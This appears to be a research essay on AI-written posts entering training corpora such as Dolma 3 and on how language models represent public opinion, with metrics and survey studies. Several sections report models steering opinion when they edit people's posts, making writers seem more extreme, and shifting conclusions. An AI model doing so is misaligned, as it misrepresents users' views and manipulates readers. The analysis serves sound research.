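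Votes don't reliably filter out AI-written comments. The Zurich team's averaged over 11 upvotes each. Our comment makes a tidy argument in polite English, so suppose it passes this filter too and Common Crawl copies the thread.

The table shows how web pages move through the pipeline that Ettinger and colleagues describe for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The document counts are theirs, but the last column is an inference from how each step works.

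| Step | Documents left | Does AI authorship make removal likelier? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 252.6 billion | No |
| Text extraction | – | No |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and spam | – | No, perhaps slightly less likely |
| English-only filter and sentence rules | 38.8 billion | No |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | Only if the text is copied |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | Only if the text is copied |
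| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Only if the text is copied |
| Quality scores and mixing weights | – | Probably not, perhaps less likely |

These steps mostly filter whole pages. If our comment is one of 80 in the thread, whether it is kept depends mainly on the other 79. For an opening post with few replies, or an article on a personal blog, the result depends more on its own text. On Reddit, AI writes a larger share of opening posts than of replies.

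Text extraction strips out the page's code and keeps the words. The software then drops pages from listed spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too few letters or a lot of repetition. A chatbot's paragraph passes these tests easily. The tests are more likely to remove human comments that consist of a link, a string of emojis or the same word typed thirty times. *Dolma* (2024) explains that Dolma, an earlier corpus from the same institute, also had filters for toxic text, which angry people write more of than chatbots do unless someone asks a chatbot for it.

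An English-only language filter can favour AI writing, because it discards a page in Portuguese but keeps it if the writer first had a model translate it into English.

Removing duplicates cuts the collection by three quarters and is the step most likely to catch a crude bot. It protects the balance of opinion much better against copying than against paraphrase. If software posts one long complaint under fifty articles, the pipeline can keep a single copy. But it only detects repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, about 85 words of English, so shorter copied comments can survive if the pages around them differ. Fifty comments that a chatbot has worded differently will also survive, even if they all make the same argument.

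When two copies of a page are nearly identical, the pipeline keeps the one from the later crawl. The later copy of a thread may lack fake comments that moderators deleted after the first crawl, but it may also include synthetic replies posted since then.

### Do quality filters favour AI text?

The next step gives every remaining page a quality score. Olmo 3's developers trained a small classifier to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages, and much of their good text came from chatbots. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the good examples came from four collections:

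- OpenHermes-2.5, a set of model-written instructions and answers
- ELI5, a set of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations
- UltraChat, a set of conversations that ChatGPT generated
- WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with ChatGPT

This sort of classifier scores a page by its words and short phrases. If many of the good examples it was trained on came from chatbots, a chatbot's comment about the high street is likely to score higher than a neighbour's.

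Developers commonly select training data with classifiers that were themselves trained partly on model output. Olmo 3's developers followed an earlier open project, DCLM, and *Gaperon* (2025) reports that DCLM's classifier was trained on synthetic instructions and high-scoring ELI5 posts. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another corpus whose developers used that classifier alongside their own, which was also trained partly on synthetic text. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that Meta used a similar classifier for Llama 3, trained on scores from an older Llama model, but Meta has not released the details of its training.

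*Gaperon* offers indirect evidence that these choices affect which text gets through. It ran four quality classifiers over a large web corpus to see how highly each would rank text resembling benchmark questions, and concluded that the way developers train a classifier can strongly influence how much of that text ends up in the training data. A classifier that favors chatbot-like text would likewise let more of it through, but the experiment did not test this.

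A more direct test suggests a smaller effect. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common, and had 35 language models write comments on the same videos. They joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and ran them through a typical series of filters, which removed duplicates, hard-to-read text, text to which a language model assigned low probability, and documents too similar in meaning to others.

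Human comments and comments written by several models told to cover different aspects of the video survived filtering about equally well. Both did better than comments from a single model without such instructions. The filters penalised similar comments and gave AI text no general advantage. Synthetic posts on a real platform are closer to the varied AI comments, because they come from thousands of people using different chatbots and prompts. A campaign run by one person with one model is closer to the single-model condition, although a careful operator could vary the prompts.

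In the same experiment, a quality classifier placed most documents from the less elaborate AI conditions in its middle tier, while human documents were more spread out. If developers discard the worst pages and repeat the best, most of this AI text would stay in the corpus, while human text would lose its lowest-rated comments and gain extra copies of its highest-rated ones. Ettinger and colleagues give an example that drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes each of the top 5% seven times.

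The experiment had two limits. Each document contained only human or only AI comments, whereas real threads mix them, and the researchers could not afford to train a large model on the documents that passed the filters. Overall, the evidence gives no reason to expect ordinary filters to remove AI-written posts. It suggests, but does not establish, that filters favour such posts.

Some pipelines also rewrite pages that the filters reject and put them back into the training data. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite discarded low-quality pages, then mixing the results with ordinary web text in equal amounts, which improved the trained model overall. Although this isn't contamination, a rambling human argument that failed the quality filter would return in a model's prose, whereas a fluent synthetic argument would have passed without being rewritten.

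### Heavy filtering and low weights

Developers discard most of what they collect. Olmo 3's developers kept 9.7 billion of 252.6 billion documents, or less than 4%, before they applied any quality scores. One objection to worrying about AI-written posts is that developers filter this heavily and also give social media little weight in what remains. But filtering changes the contamination rate c only if synthetic and human posts survive it at different rates.

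Let r be the average number of copies of a synthetic post in the final corpus, divided by the same average for a human post. If the share of synthetic posts is c before filtering, then afterwards it is

rc / (rc + 1 − c).

When r is 1, this equals c, no matter how many documents the developer discards. If c is 5%, an r of 2 raises it to about 9.5%, and an r of ½ lowers it to about 2.6%. Tripto and colleagues' results suggest that r is close to 1 for varied AI text and lower for repetitive text. The chatbot examples in the quality classifiers suggest that it might be higher. Within a long thread, r should still be near 1, because the developer keeps or discards the human and synthetic comments together.

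The second part of the objection is partly right. Olmo 3's developers chose how much of each kind of text to use by training many small models on different mixtures and looking for the mixture that did best on their tests. This greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software pages. The tests measure knowledge and skill, so there is no particular reason to expect the chosen mixture to preserve arguments about politics. Tripto and colleagues likewise conclude that standard filters favour structured, informative text and under-represent social discussion.

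A low weight still doesn't change the mix of human and synthetic posts in the remaining discussion. In the town with 1,000 human posts and 250 synthetic ones, halving the weight of local politics makes them count as 500 and 125, so the synthetic share, c, is still 20%. Olmo 3's developers also didn't single out social media for a low weight, because they sorted web pages by topic, not format. A low weight for politics reduces the share of political journalism and pages that report polls, as well as political threads. The model trains on less text about the question, so each source has less influence.

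Developers can reintroduce social media text in later training stages. Olmo 3's developers turned Reddit text into multiple-choice questions, which made up about 6% of the tokens in one such stage. The questions covered academic subjects, so they probably contained little political opinion.

### Why recent opinion is the most exposed

An old corpus doesn't gain new synthetic posts. A developer who reuses a web crawl from 2021 gets almost no chatbot text, because ChatGPT did not exist yet, and a forum archive from that year will stay free of it as long as nobody edits the archive. Some of Olmo 3's other sources are nearly as old. Its Wikipedia text ends in March 2023 and its collection of maths papers ends in April 2023.

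Old posts don't cover new questions. A model whose training data ends in December 2024 has no posts about a tax that a government proposed in 2026. The developer then has to collect recent posts, with no older human posts to dilute any synthetic ones, or let the chatbot search the web when someone asks. Between August 2024 and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited Reddit more often than any other site, according to figures from the analytics company Profound that CJR reports. A synthetic comment that a chatbot finds by searching can influence its answer without passing through any of the training filters.

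Older questions have a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose that 60% of the town wanted to close the high street in 2021 and only 50% do now. The posts from 2021 were written by people, but they reflect the old figure of 60%. Only recent posts show the change, so synthetic posts could hide or exaggerate it even if they make up a small share of the whole corpus. A developer can reduce contamination by relying on older text, but the model's picture of opinion will then be out of date.

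## What it means for a model to represent public opinion

A language model can represent public opinion in three senses, which studies often run together. In the case of closing the high street to cars:

- The model's default opinion is what it says when a user asks whether the town should close the street.
- Its group answer is what it says when a user tells it to reply as a member of some group, such as local shopkeepers.
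- Its population estimate is the percentage of the town that it says is in favour.

Suppose half of a town supports a proposal, but only 20% of its shopkeepers do. A chatbot might always say yes by default, always say no when told to answer as a shopkeeper, and estimate the town's support at 50%. Its estimate would be right, but its default opinion would match only half the town, and the shopkeepers it simulates would be more united than the real ones.

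Real models show similar gaps. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model assigned a probability of 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", an answer that about 31% of both Americans and Russians choose. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, it assigned 73.9% to that answer and only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians choose.

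Models are often better at describing how answers are distributed than at reproducing that distribution. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how often a biased coin lands heads. The models could write out roughly the right percentages, but the probabilities they gave to "heads" and "tails" as answers were far off. The researchers also tested models on three sets of opinion questions, measuring error as the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the group's real answers. GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it wrote out a group's percentages. When the researchers used its answer probabilities instead, the error was 0.550, which is worse than the 0.363 they got by treating every option as equally likely.

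The gap remains in some newer models. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two formats in three open models, including a recent Olmo. On 37% of questions, the option the model gave the largest percentage was not the one it would have picked as its answer.

Synthetic posts are a concern mainly because of their possible effect on how models represent other people's opinions, so population estimates and group answers matter most. Many studies measure only default opinions, which are easier to test but less relevant to this concern.

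### Scoring the match

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score that later studies have reused. It compares two opinion distributions, meaning the shares of a population's or a model's answers that fall on each option. The researchers calculate the model's distribution from the probability it assigns to each answer letter, leaving out refusals.

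They number the options from 1 to N and calculate the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, counting the share of answers moved and how many steps each one moves. The score for a question is

1 − W/(N − 1),

where N − 1 is the largest distance possible. Representativeness is the average of this score over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

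Suppose people's answers to a five-point question split 30/15/10/15/30, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a model always picks the middle option. To match the model, the 30% at each end must move two steps and the 15% on each side must move one:

W = 2 × (0.30 × 2) + 2 × (0.15 × 1) = 1.5.

The score is therefore 1 − 1.5/4 = 0.625.

Durmus and colleagues used a different score for their global questions, 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, this distance is

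√[½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)],

where each sum runs over the options. With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1. It ignores the order of the options, so "agree" is as far from "strongly agree" as "strongly disagree" is. The table applies both scores to three very simple models answering the same five-point question.

| Model's answers | 1 − W/(N − 1) | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
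| Always the middle option | 0.625 | 0.13 |
| Always "strongly agree" | 0.500 | 0.30 |
| 20% on each option | 0.925 | 0.82 |

The two scores rank the first two models differently. The middle option is closer to people's answers on average, but few people choose it. Both scores are highest for the even spread, which a model could produce without knowing anything about the question.

Neither score detects contamination well by itself. In the high street example, synthetic posts moved the prediction from 60% to 68%. On a two-option question, that lowers the Santurkar score against human posts from 1 to 0.92. A move to 52% would lower it by the same amount, so the score doesn't show which way the model drifted. This drop would lower the average over the 1,498 questions that Santurkar and colleagues used by only about 0.00005. Changes in rare views also have little effect. If a view's share falls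 from 3% to 2.4%, the score for that question changes by at most 0.006. A study of synthetic posts would have to report the shares for each question, not only an average.

### What the first studies found

Santurkar and colleagues took their questions from Pew surveys of Americans and tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Most models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Each of the 60 demographic groups the researchers scored matched the whole population better than any model did. People over 65, widowed people and Mormons were among the groups the models represented worst.

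Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually made its answers slightly closer to that group's, but the models still represented some groups much better than others. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%, while the views of real Democrats are far more varied.

Durmus and colleagues asked their model 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Its default answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak these languages. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians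 chose.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer models still match public opinion in some countries much better than in others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared percentages that models wrote out for 144 World Values Survey questions with answers from 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862 on the Santurkar measure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Unlike in the 2023 study, asking in a country's own language usually improved the match.

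High scores of this kind can be misleading. The 2025 study found that models matched Mongolia surprisingly well and suggested that they had picked up signals from regional media. A year later, the same researchers offered a simpler explanation in *Speak vs. Know*. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and so are the percentages that models tend to write. Of the 66 countries and regions, Olmo matched only one better than Mongolia, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

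Two studies measured models' default opinions through open-ended conversation instead of survey questions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated frontier models' answers to prompts from Reddit users. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in multi-turn role-play on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, and Grok's average of −7.8 was not statistically different from zero.

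Models also show too little disagreement when they simulate groups. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model simulating survey respondents came within 0.10 of the real average, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 14 of 22 questions, but the simulated people agreed with each other more than real people do. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that simulating people one at a time with GPT-4o mini often produced almost the same answer every time, because the model kept returning the most probable one.

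Studies disagree about whether models exaggerate the differences between groups. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), by contrast, found that replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity moved the answers by less than 2% of their error. The studies used different models and prompts, and the effect of a stated identity may depend heavily on both. In either case, the model poorly represents who holds which view.

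The newest models also judge other people more kindly than the public does. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave models personas matched to a human sample and asked why a doctor had reported a colleague's fraud. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all rated the doctor as more concerned for others, and less motivated to harm the colleague, than the human participants did.

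Wu and Shi examined the internal activity of a smaller open model, Gemma 4 12B, to find out whether models represent the harsher judgement internally but leave it out of their answers. Signs of selfish or hostile motives were about as weak inside the model as in its ratings, so the training had not simply suppressed them in the output. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people suggested a hostile motive in their own words, while at most 1% of Gemma's answers did. When the researchers added a grudge to the story, Gemma named such a motive in 55% to 93% of answers, so it could express the cynical view but rarely did without such a cue. A similar test could show whether a model that omits a rare opinion can no longer express it or just seldom does.

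### Objections to survey-style tests

One objection is that the results of these tests reflect the questionnaire as much as the model. Models can change their answers when researchers reword a question or reorder the options. Forcing a model to choose between two options may also produce a stance it would never take in conversation, a limitation that Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge for their own test in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*.

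Researchers can reduce the effect of wording and order by averaging over many versions. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt formats and with the options in different orders, and their main results held. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used 72 versions of each of 239 political statements and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement. Averaging can't produce a meaningful stance from answers that vary at random, but it does distinguish a model that answers this way from one with a consistent stance.

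Researchers can answer the forced-choice objection by also testing models in free conversation. The two open-ended studies found that most models lean liberal there too. In *PoliticsBench*, no model's score moved by more than 8.5 points on the 200-point scale between the first and last stages of a conversation. But the results of open-ended tests also depend on their design. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which tested GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, warns that the way researchers construct prompts can confound the political stance they measure.

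The objection remains serious for group answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) shows that a prompt that better predicts individuals' answers can make the overall split less accurate. On a question about vaccine safety, models avoided the neutral option, which people often use to mean that they have no opinion. A model that gives everyone a view will overstate the share of people who have an opinion.

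These problems matter less when researchers compare two versions of one model, one trained with synthetic posts and one without. If both versions answer identical prompts, any wording bias that affects them equally will cancel out, but it would remain in a single score for a finished chatbot.

### How training text shapes the answers

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, gave early evidence that the text a model is trained on affects whose opinions it predicts. They started with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and trained copies on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. They measured how much this training raised or lowered the probability of words such as "necessary" in a sentence about closing businesses, and compared each outlet's results with survey answers from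 people who named it as their main news source.

The correlation with the survey answers rose from 0.274 for BERT without the extra training to 0.458 with it, which still accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the answers. Because people also choose outlets they already agree with, the result doesn't show that the news changed its audience's minds, only that a model can learn an audience's opinions from text written mostly by other people.

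In a more direct experiment, Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) gave Llama 2 13B, an older open model, extra pre-training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Unscripted articles on the same topics and from the same dates had a weaker effect, so the slant mattered as well as the subject.

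The effect persisted after post-training, which supports the last premise of the argument about synthetic posts. But the model had seen little Chinese before, and it was trained on the articles in a concentrated batch. The same number of articles scattered through a modern training corpus would probably have less influence. A corpus-wide share can also understate how common such text is on particular topics. In the study, about 1.6% of documents in the Chinese part of one open corpus closely matched state-coordinated text, but the share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

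Ceron and colleagues looked for the same link in ordinary training data. They classified the stances of documents in the corpora behind three open model families and compared them with the models' own stances on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88, and it was already above 0.9 for the Olmo 3 base model. But the corpora's stances also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match even a corpus it wasn't trained on. The researchers say their result doesn't establish that changing the data would change the model's stances.

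### What post-training changes

Comparing finished chatbots can't separate the effect of the training text from the effect of post-training. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models from different regions rate political figures differently, but both the training text and the moderation rules vary by region. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version separates the two effects better.

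Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' answers were closest to those of moderate, lower-income Americans, while the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy ones. The base model ada had a similarity score of 0.811 with very conservative people and 0.791 with very liberal ones. The post-trained model text-davinci-003 scored lower with both groups, but its score was higher with very liberal people (0.711) than with very conservative ones (0.661). Durmus and colleagues, by contrast, found that the amount of training from human feedback did not strongly affect which countries their model resembled.

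In Olmo 3, post-training seems to strengthen a lean the base model already has. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in its main pre-training corpus and by 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning data. The model's stances also leaned left at every stage. Post-training can also make models less likely to take sides. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Gemma 3 to 22.1% in the post-trained version, and it also rose in the Llama and Qwen models.

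Developers can change how often a chatbot states a position from one release to the next. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had simulated users discuss abortion with Grok. When users said they were strongly liberal, Grok 3 gave a position by the third turn in 56% of conversations in February 2026, while Grok 4.3 did so in 30% in July. A change in a chatbot's stated opinions between releases is therefore weak evidence that its training corpus has changed.

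A formula explains how post-training can turn a mild preference into a nearly unanimous one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, start from a standard result about training that rewards some answers over others. For two answers, it becomes

new odds = base odds × exp(βd),

where d is the difference in reward and β is larger when training lets the model move further from its base version. Suppose training rewards calling the high street closure "good", and βd is 1. A base model that says "good" 60% of the time ends up at about 80%, and one that synthetic posts have moved to 68% ends up at about 85%. The eight-point shift has shrunk to five points. If βd is 5, both models say "good" more than 99% of the time, and the difference nearly disappears.

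Strong post-training could hide contamination in a model's default opinions. It need not hide contamination in the model's estimates of public opinion, because a developer can reward accurate percentages regardless of which side is ahead. A test of default opinions alone could therefore miss a shift that remains in those estimates.

One-sided training can also make a model worse at answering as a particular group would. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. Extra training on recognition restored much of the ability. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the experiments show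 that this effect is possible but don't measure how far it has occurred in commercial chatbots.

### Human posters were never a sample of the public

Even a perfect record of human posts would misrepresent public opinion. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, evenly divided over a proposal for its high street. If 200 supporters write three posts each and 100 opponents write four each, 60% of the 1,000 posts will be in favour, and only 3% of the adults will have written any. Pollsters can weight their respondents to match the population's age, sex and education, but few posts include enough information about the writer for developers to do the same.

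Let g be the share of the public in favour. With h, s and c as before, the difference between the posts in the corpus and the public is

(h − g) + c(s − h).

The first part of the error comes from which people post and how often, and the second comes from contamination by synthetic posts. In the high street example, where all the synthetic posts are in favour, the first part is 10 points and the second is 8. Removing every synthetic post would still leave the corpus 10 points away from public opinion.

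Xu and colleagues provide the closest evidence that models learn this kind of error. They compared eight models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with public surveys and with documents about the cases in five training corpora. The instruction-tuned Olmo model's views had a 0.63 correlation with those in its own corpus, while most models' views didn't correlate significantly with the public's. The documents came from across the web, not just social media, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of who posts. It does show that a model's views can match its training text more closely than they match public opinion.

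Polls are not a perfect standard either. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that "public opinion" can mean the beliefs people hold or the answers they give to a survey, which depend on how the questions are asked. AI programs that answer online polls could make survey answers a worse guide to people's beliefs. But pollsters try to reach people who would never post, so polls remain the better check on a model's estimates of public opinion. To isolate the damage from synthetic posts, researchers would also need a comparison model trained on the same corpus without those posts.

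## How opinions in AI-written posts differ from people's

The third premise is that synthetic posts split between the sides of a question differently from human posts, so s − h is not zero. The most direct test would be to sort posts on one question into human and synthetic and count how many of each take each side. Most of the recent evidence is less direct. Some studies compare AI-written web pages with other pages, some give people's drafts to a model and measure what changes, and some have models answer surveys in place of people.

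### AI-written web pages

The broadest evidence comes from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which found that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from zero before ChatGPT. The researchers drew 33 monthly samples of new websites from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and designed them so that a few popular sites wouldn't dominate. They ran the longest paragraph on each page through Pangram's AI-text detector, excluding paragraphs that had fewer than 100 words or weren't in English.

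On average, the AI pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than pages without AI text were (0.0701 compared with 0.0526). Their average positive-sentiment score was 107% higher (0.7042 compared with 0.3400). Both measures tended to be higher in months with more AI text, with correlations of 0.47 for similarity and 0.56 for positive sentiment.

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of AI text and factual errors, padding, links to other sites or uniformity of style. Most American adults in their survey expected otherwise. For example, 83% agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing. The data can't rule out small effects, though. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, and the one for style was 0.24. The style measure was also crude, since it only compared which three-character sequences the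 pages shared.

The researchers think the greater similarity may mean that the range of views online is narrowing, but similarity is only indirect evidence about opinion. The software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists. An essay for closing the high street and an essay against it would probably be rated very similar, because both discuss shops, traffic and the same street. A recipe and a tax return guide would be rated very different, although neither contains an opinion. AI pages may be more alike just because people generate them about fewer subjects.

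Sentiment is just as hard to interpret, because people can argue cheerfully for either side. A difference in sentiment could still matter on questions where one side's case is mostly complaints. The study also covers websites rather than posts, and its 100-word minimum would exclude most comments.

### What a model changes in a draft

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) compares opinions on the same question before and after AI editing. The researchers gave nine models human-written sentences and tweets on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn the sentences into posts and improve the tweets while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered its users a similar tool for more than two years before discontinuing it.

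Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If x is the score of the original and y the score of the edited version, the bias is

β = y − x.

The researchers sampled posts from both sides equally, so if a model merely made everyone sound more certain, the positive and negative values of β would roughly cancel out. A nonzero average means the model shifts posts in one direction.

When Gemma 3 12B improved the tweets, it introduced a significant bias against atheism and in favour of every other topic. Most of the other models behaved similarly. The researchers' announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), reports that models tended to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to push against atheism and the death penalty.

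The main analysis left out any edit that moved a post to the other side, on the assumption that its author wouldn't publish it. The results therefore describe changes in how strongly posts express a view. A mild supporter of gun control ends up with a stronger post, and an opponent with a weaker one. These changes wouldn't affect a count of posts for and against, but they would change the distribution on a five-point scale.

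Some of the measured bias may be tone rather than opinion. The tweets covered both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and a general drift towards "in favour" across such mixed topics would be expected if models make everything sound more positive. The scoring software compares each post's embedding with those of human posts on each side, so it might score a cheerful rewrite as more favourable. As a check, the researchers told the models to adopt various ideological viewpoints. As the instructions became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, so the scores do reflect opinion. This doesn't rule out an effect of tone, although a cheerful tone would not explain the shifts against atheism and the death penalty.

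A chatbot's stated opinions only partly predict how its edits change the opinions in people's posts. The correlation between the two was 0.41 across models and topics. The models' stated opinions of atheism were favourable, for example, but their edits made people's posts less favourable to it. Testing stated opinions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the opinions in AI-written posts.

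The direction of the difference can also depend on a platform's instructions to its model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to people's posts, and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Of Grok's claims about the pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. For the pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced the imbalance to one instruction to give "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, neither the difference in support nor the difference in opposition was statistically significant. The study tested explanations of posts, but a platform could change the instructions of a tool that drafts posts just as easily.

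### People still choose what to post

People who have a model polish a post still decide whether to publish it. If they reject or correct drafts that misstate their views, AI-assisted posts should reflect opinion nearly as well as unassisted ones.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with three political propositions, and to list reasons and write a paragraph about each. One of three AI models then wrote its own paragraph from the participant's rating, reasons or paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose whether they would rather use it or their own.

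Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time, mostly lightly, and preferred it to their own version in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than they had. This supports the idea that AI-assisted posts are sincere.

But about 10,000 other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, read the paragraphs and got a different impression of the writers. The AI versions made the same people seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. They also made them seem less angry and more optimistic. The impressions were more uniform on 22 of 29 measures. These results exclude the AI versions that writers had rejected in favour of their own.

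Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred its text. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help either. In another experiment, software picked the draft closest to the writer's stance, which cut the exaggeration by 55%. But the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%, apparently because the less exaggerated drafts also seemed less clear and confident.

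The AI versions also made their writers seem much more likely to be well educated, well paid and native speakers of English. If a shopkeeper's complaint about the high street reads like a consultant's, a language model trained on it learns roughly the right opinion but associates it with the wrong sort of person.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who had the chatbot write much of their essay than among people without one. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays similar to those written without it.

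AI probably made one group sound more extreme and the other more neutral because the two groups gave the model different amounts of their own opinion. Röttger's participants always supplied a position or reasons, which the model then argued for confidently. Heavy users in the other study could ask the chatbot to answer an open question, and chatbots often answer such questions by presenting both sides. It's also possible that people without a firm view of money and happiness were more likely to let the chatbot write the essay, since participants in that study chose how much to use it. The two studies also differed in their topics and models.

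Even light editing can change the opinion a text expresses, however. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three newer models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. All three shifted the essays in a similar direction, which the researchers describe as more supportive of self-driving cars. The models sometimes changed a writer's conclusion even when asked only to correct grammar. When given general editing instructions, they also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which removes much of the first-person experience that makes posts useful as evidence of what people think.

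AI can influence people's opinions while they are still forming them. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested text for one side. The suggestions strongly predicted which topics appeared in people's essays, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. In interviews with 19 other participants, people said they felt in control because they could reject anything they disagreed with. One had planned to write mostly about social media's benefits but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

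When people write posts with an AI assistant, their own opinions may change along with the text. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment with 1,506 people that a biased assistant shifted both the opinions in participants' posts and their answers to a survey afterwards. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were unaware of the bias. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, so ordinary writing tools probably have a weaker effect.

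If a person's opinion really has changed, the post records it correctly. A model that learns from the post isn't making a mistake, because a poll would show the same change. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated how such changes might spread. In their simulation, each user's opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with, which has weight λ, and the opinions in their contacts' posts. Suppose AI edits every post, keeping a share m of the original opinion and replacing the rest with a fixed opinion of its own. If all users are equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the long-run shift in average opinion is the bias from a single round of editing multiplied by

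(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)].

With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9. In simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with 60% of users relying on Gemma, it reached 8.9 in the most extreme setting. These figures depend on the assumption that people keep averaging their opinions with what they read. Nobody has observed such a shift in opinion on a real platform, but if it happened, human posts and public opinion would move together, and comparing a model with polls wouldn't reveal any error.

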